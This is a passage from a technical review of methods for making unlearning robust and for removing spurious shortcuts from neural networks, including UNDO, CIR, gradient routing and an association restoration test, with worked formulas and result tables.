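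They explain this with a teacher that has learned that a company has data centres in two places. Given a harmless sentence about the first place, the teacher also assigns some probability to the second, and the student learns both. Hinton's student learned to recognise a digit missing from its training data in the same way. Removing examples from the student's data therefore doesn't replace cleaning the teacher's outputs.

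### UNDO: damage the weights, then repair them

Distilling into random weights cost Lee and colleagues about as much as training a new model. They therefore looked for a compromise, which they call UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs):

1. Suppress the unwanted skill in a trained model.
2. Copy this model and damage every weight in the copy.
3. Train the damaged copy to match the outputs of the undamaged suppressed model. Stop when it reaches 95% of that model's performance on the wanted skills, or after one pass through the pretraining data.

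The second step is a form of shrink-and-perturb:

θ' = (1 − α) · θ + α · β · N

Here θ is a weight of the suppressed model and N is a random number of the kind used for random initialisation. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old weight to give up, and β sets the strength of the noise. With a weight of 0.50, a random number of 0.20, α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the new weight is

0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.20 + 0.012 = 0.212

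Shrinking the copied weights, which α controls, causes almost all of the change. The noise, which β controls, mattered much less in the experiments, and shrinking could also work without it. With α = 0 the copy is undamaged, and with both α and β at 1 it is an ordinary randomly initialised network.

Lee and colleagues measured robustness as a share of the distance between two reference models:

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_suppressed) / (P_filtered − P_suppressed)

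Each P is performance on the unwanted skill after the relearning test, and "filtered" means a model trained from the start on data without the skill. For example, if the suppressed model recovers to 80% accuracy, the filtered model reaches 50%, and the UNDO model reaches 65%, then the robustness is (65 − 80) / (50 − 80), or 0.5.

Robustness and the computation required both rose with α. For Korean, the relation was roughly linear, and even α = 0.2 made a noticeable difference. For multiplication and division, the benefit became meaningful only from about 0.55. At α = 0.6, recovery took about 35% of the pretraining data in the language experiment and 20% in the arithmetic one. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation that retraining required.

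That is a modest saving. In the discussion under the team's post, one reader called the results underwhelming because a robustness of 0.5 takes about 30% of the compute needed for full retraining. The reader thought a useful method would get close to full robustness with 1%. The team replied that developers may have faster ways to distil. They had kept the temperature at 1, and they had trained their original models only briefly, which makes distillation look compute-heavy by comparison.

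UNDO did less well on a model that others had trained. Lee and colleagues applied it to Google's Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion weights, to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. With α = 0.25 and no noise, the knowledge became harder to relearn, but the model scored 4.88% lower on average on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Other methods offered a similar trade-off between robustness and general ability. Stronger damage was not practical. After distillation, the MMLU score fell from the original model's 55% to 37% at α = 0.35 and to 25% at α = 0.6, which is the score expected from guessing among four options.

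Lee and colleagues blame too little training. They distilled on 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the 2 trillion that Gemma was trained on. Their explanation is reasonable, but it leaves open whether UNDO beats simpler methods on a fully trained model.

### Is damage necessary?

In a later post, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, the lead author argues that networks do not store each skill separately, so removing one properly means rebuilding much of the structure that supports the others. On this view, robust removal requires damaging the network enough, but doing so does not guarantee it, and a robust method that needs little compute may be impossible.

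An earlier result suggests the opposite. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) ran the same relearning test after each of 50 attempts to remove knowledge from a model. Relearning usually restored what the model had lost after its general performance began to suffer, but not what it had lost before then. Resistance to relearning could collapse once the loss on other text had worsened by as little as 0.1%.

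UNDO damages the whole network and then repairs it, whereas CIR tries to change only what the unwanted knowledge uses. The two claims are partly compatible, since precise changes might work for isolated facts but fail for broad skills such as a language. Still, the CIR result is evidence against the idea that removal always requires visible damage.

The follow-up post also cites subliminal learning as support, on the grounds that hidden traits do not pass between networks with different starting weights. Tang and colleagues did find such transfer, though it was weaker and less frequent, so random initialisation reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

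Another option is to plan the removal before training the teacher. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserve some attention heads and feed-forward neurons for the unwanted subject. Examples labelled as on that subject may change only the reserved weights, and examples labelled as harmless run with the reserved weights switched off. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

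They tested this on a language model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. Relearning biology took 92 million tokens, compared with 13 million after RMU. It also took 92 million tokens when all articles on biology and neighbouring subjects were removed from the training data. Training took about 6% more computation to reach the same general ability.

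The method tolerates labelling mistakes better than filtering does, because unlabelled biology text also tends to change the reserved weights. Filtering at scale is imprecise. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98% of the relevant text, but only 44% of the text it flagged was relevant, and it removed over 8% of the training data.

A teacher built this way would suit a student that starts from its weights, because the student could leave out the reserved neurons. It is much less clear which examples should train those neurons when the behaviour to be removed is a shortcut.

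### Shortcuts that are still connected

The work on removed skills has a close counterpart for shortcuts. Lu and Ji (2026), in *Association Restoration Test*, asked whether debiased image classifiers still contain a usable link from the spurious feature to the label. Their test does not involve any further training:

1. Take the features that enter the network's last layer. Within each class, find the direction that separates the two values of the spurious feature, such as men and women among people with blond hair.
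2. For each test picture, triple the part of its features that lies along this direction.
3. Pass the altered features through the original last layer and see whether the shortcut's errors return.

In the Waterbirds example, suppose debiasing has changed the score from 2 · bird + 3 · background to 2 · bird + 1 · background. A waterbird on land now scores 2 − 1 = 1, so it is classified correctly. Tripling the background feature changes the score to 2 − 3 = −1, and the bird is misclassified again. If the background's weight were 0, tripling the feature would not change the score.

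All the networks were ResNet-50s that started from ImageNet weights. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent for hair colour in CelebA, and for a set of dog photographs in which small dogs are mostly indoors and big dogs mostly outdoors. The figures after the test are calculated from the drops Lu and Ji report.

| Training | Faces, before | Faces, after | Dogs, before | Dogs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
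| Ordinary | 36.7 | 13.9 | 33.4 | 2.0 |
| Balanced data from the start | 80.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 | 75.2 |
| New last layer | 81.7 | 57.2 | 86.0 | 74.6 |
| Group DRO | 82.6 | 58.9 | 85.6 | 74.8 |
| A-NegGrad+ (makes the spurious feature hard to read) | 81.8 | 46.1 | 70.6 | 34.4 |
| A-SSD (weakens the weights linked to it) | 81.1 | 33.3 | 64.6 | 43.6 |

On faces, five debiased networks had worst-group accuracies between 80.6% and 82.6% before the test, and between 33.3% and 77.9% after it. Tripling a random direction instead lowered accuracy by only about 0.1 points, so the drop does not come from disturbing the features in general.

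The network trained on balanced data was the most stable on all three of Lu and Ji's main data sets. It started from weights without this particular shortcut, and its training data did little to encourage one. The other networks had mostly learned to discount a cue that was still easy to read from their features.

The test is deliberately severe, because it triples the spurious feature and uses the correct label to choose the direction, neither of which happens in ordinary use. Ordinary training also gave an unusually low worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, 11.8% against 60% or more in the earlier experiments. Still, the results on faces show that networks with good worst-group accuracy can retain very different amounts of the shortcut.

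Lu and Ji also tried to cut the connection by retraining the last layer of the A-NegGrad+ network on ordinary and altered features together. This worked well on dogs, where accuracy was 79.2% before the test and 74.8% after it. On faces, the network became resistant, but its ordinary worst-group accuracy fell from 81.8% to 50.6%.

### What carries over to shortcuts

Lee and colleagues' result applies to shortcuts only in part, for three reasons.

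Their networks were all the same size. A smaller student that starts from a suppressed teacher's weights would inherit some of the latent capability and lose the rest in the cut. The cut also damages the network, but this may not be enough to replace UNDO. The narrowed Llama model still benefited from its copied weights after an apparent collapse, and a shortcut could survive in the same way.

The targets were also skills with their own recognisable inputs. Korean text is easy to tell from English, so a method can suppress one and preserve the other. But a shortcut uses the same pictures as the core feature. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates two aims that researchers often confuse. One is to undo the influence of particular examples. The other is to remove a whole behaviour that those examples represent, and only this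 aim makes sense for a shortcut.

In Waterbirds, for example, a network learns the shortcut from the pictures in which bird and background agree. Deleting those pictures would leave only birds on the wrong background, and a network trained on the rest could reach perfect accuracy by learning the opposite shortcut.

Removal methods can also remove the wrong features. *Easy to Learn, Yet Hard to Forget* (2026) found that trying to make a biased classifier forget a class mainly removed the shortcut for that class and left the real features. An attempt to remove a shortcut could presumably do the reverse, removing the real features and leaving the shortcut, which is a reason to test the real features separately.

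Finally, Lee and colleagues cleaned the teacher's outputs before distilling. Starting a student from random weights does not protect it from a shortcut present in its teacher's outputs. A clean teacher is also not enough when the student's own data favour the shortcut, as Chormai and colleagues found with their planted digits.

The goal is also different. Any trace of dangerous knowledge in a model is a problem, but a bird classifier can safely contain a water detector as long as its later layers ignore it. The detector becomes a problem when someone trains the network further on data in which water predicts the label. The equivalent of a relearning test would be to train the network briefly on such data and compare it with one that started from a clean teacher's weights.

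### Which remedy fits which route?

The table groups the remedies by the route of inheritance they block. The first five act on the student's weights, though some also need special data.

| Route | Remedy | What it needs | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Random initialisation | Plenty of training data | Loses the head start, worth 9 points for ViT-T on CIFAR-100 |
| Weights | Copy from a teacher without the shortcut | Clean data for a second teacher | The price of training that teacher |
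| Weights | UNDO | A suppressed teacher and much unlabelled data | 60–80% of retraining at full strength; untested on shortcuts |
| Weights | Connectivity-based fine-tuning | Examples with the cue and a small set without it | Incomplete on harder tasks |
| Weights | Last-layer retraining | A small balanced data set | The cue stays in the features and may remain usable |
| Outputs | Debias or suppress the teacher before distilling | Labels for the groups or the unwanted behaviour | Fails if the teacher's outputs still reveal the cue |
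| Outputs | Train on labels alone | A label for every example | Loses the gain from distillation |
| Data | Better distillation data, with more weight on examples that contradict the cue | Enough such examples, and usually group labels | Collecting or finding them |

The right choice among these depends on the results of the controls. If a randomly initialised student without a teacher relies on the cue just as much, new starting weights will not help, and the data should be changed instead. If the student relies on the cue more only when it starts from copied weights, the remedies in the first five rows are the relevant ones. If the effect appears only with distillation, the teacher's outputs are probably the source.

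The training data are worth addressing in any case, because a cue that is always right in them can undo the other remedies. But debiasing the teacher has to come first, because examples that contradict the cue also help a student copy a biased teacher's shortcut.

For a small student, the natural sequence would be to debias the teacher, copy part of its weights, shrink them, and distil on data that break the correlation. In the discussion of their post, Lee's team suggested a similar approach, distilling into a damaged copy of a smaller model. They expected this to be faster than repairing a full-size model, but gave no results.
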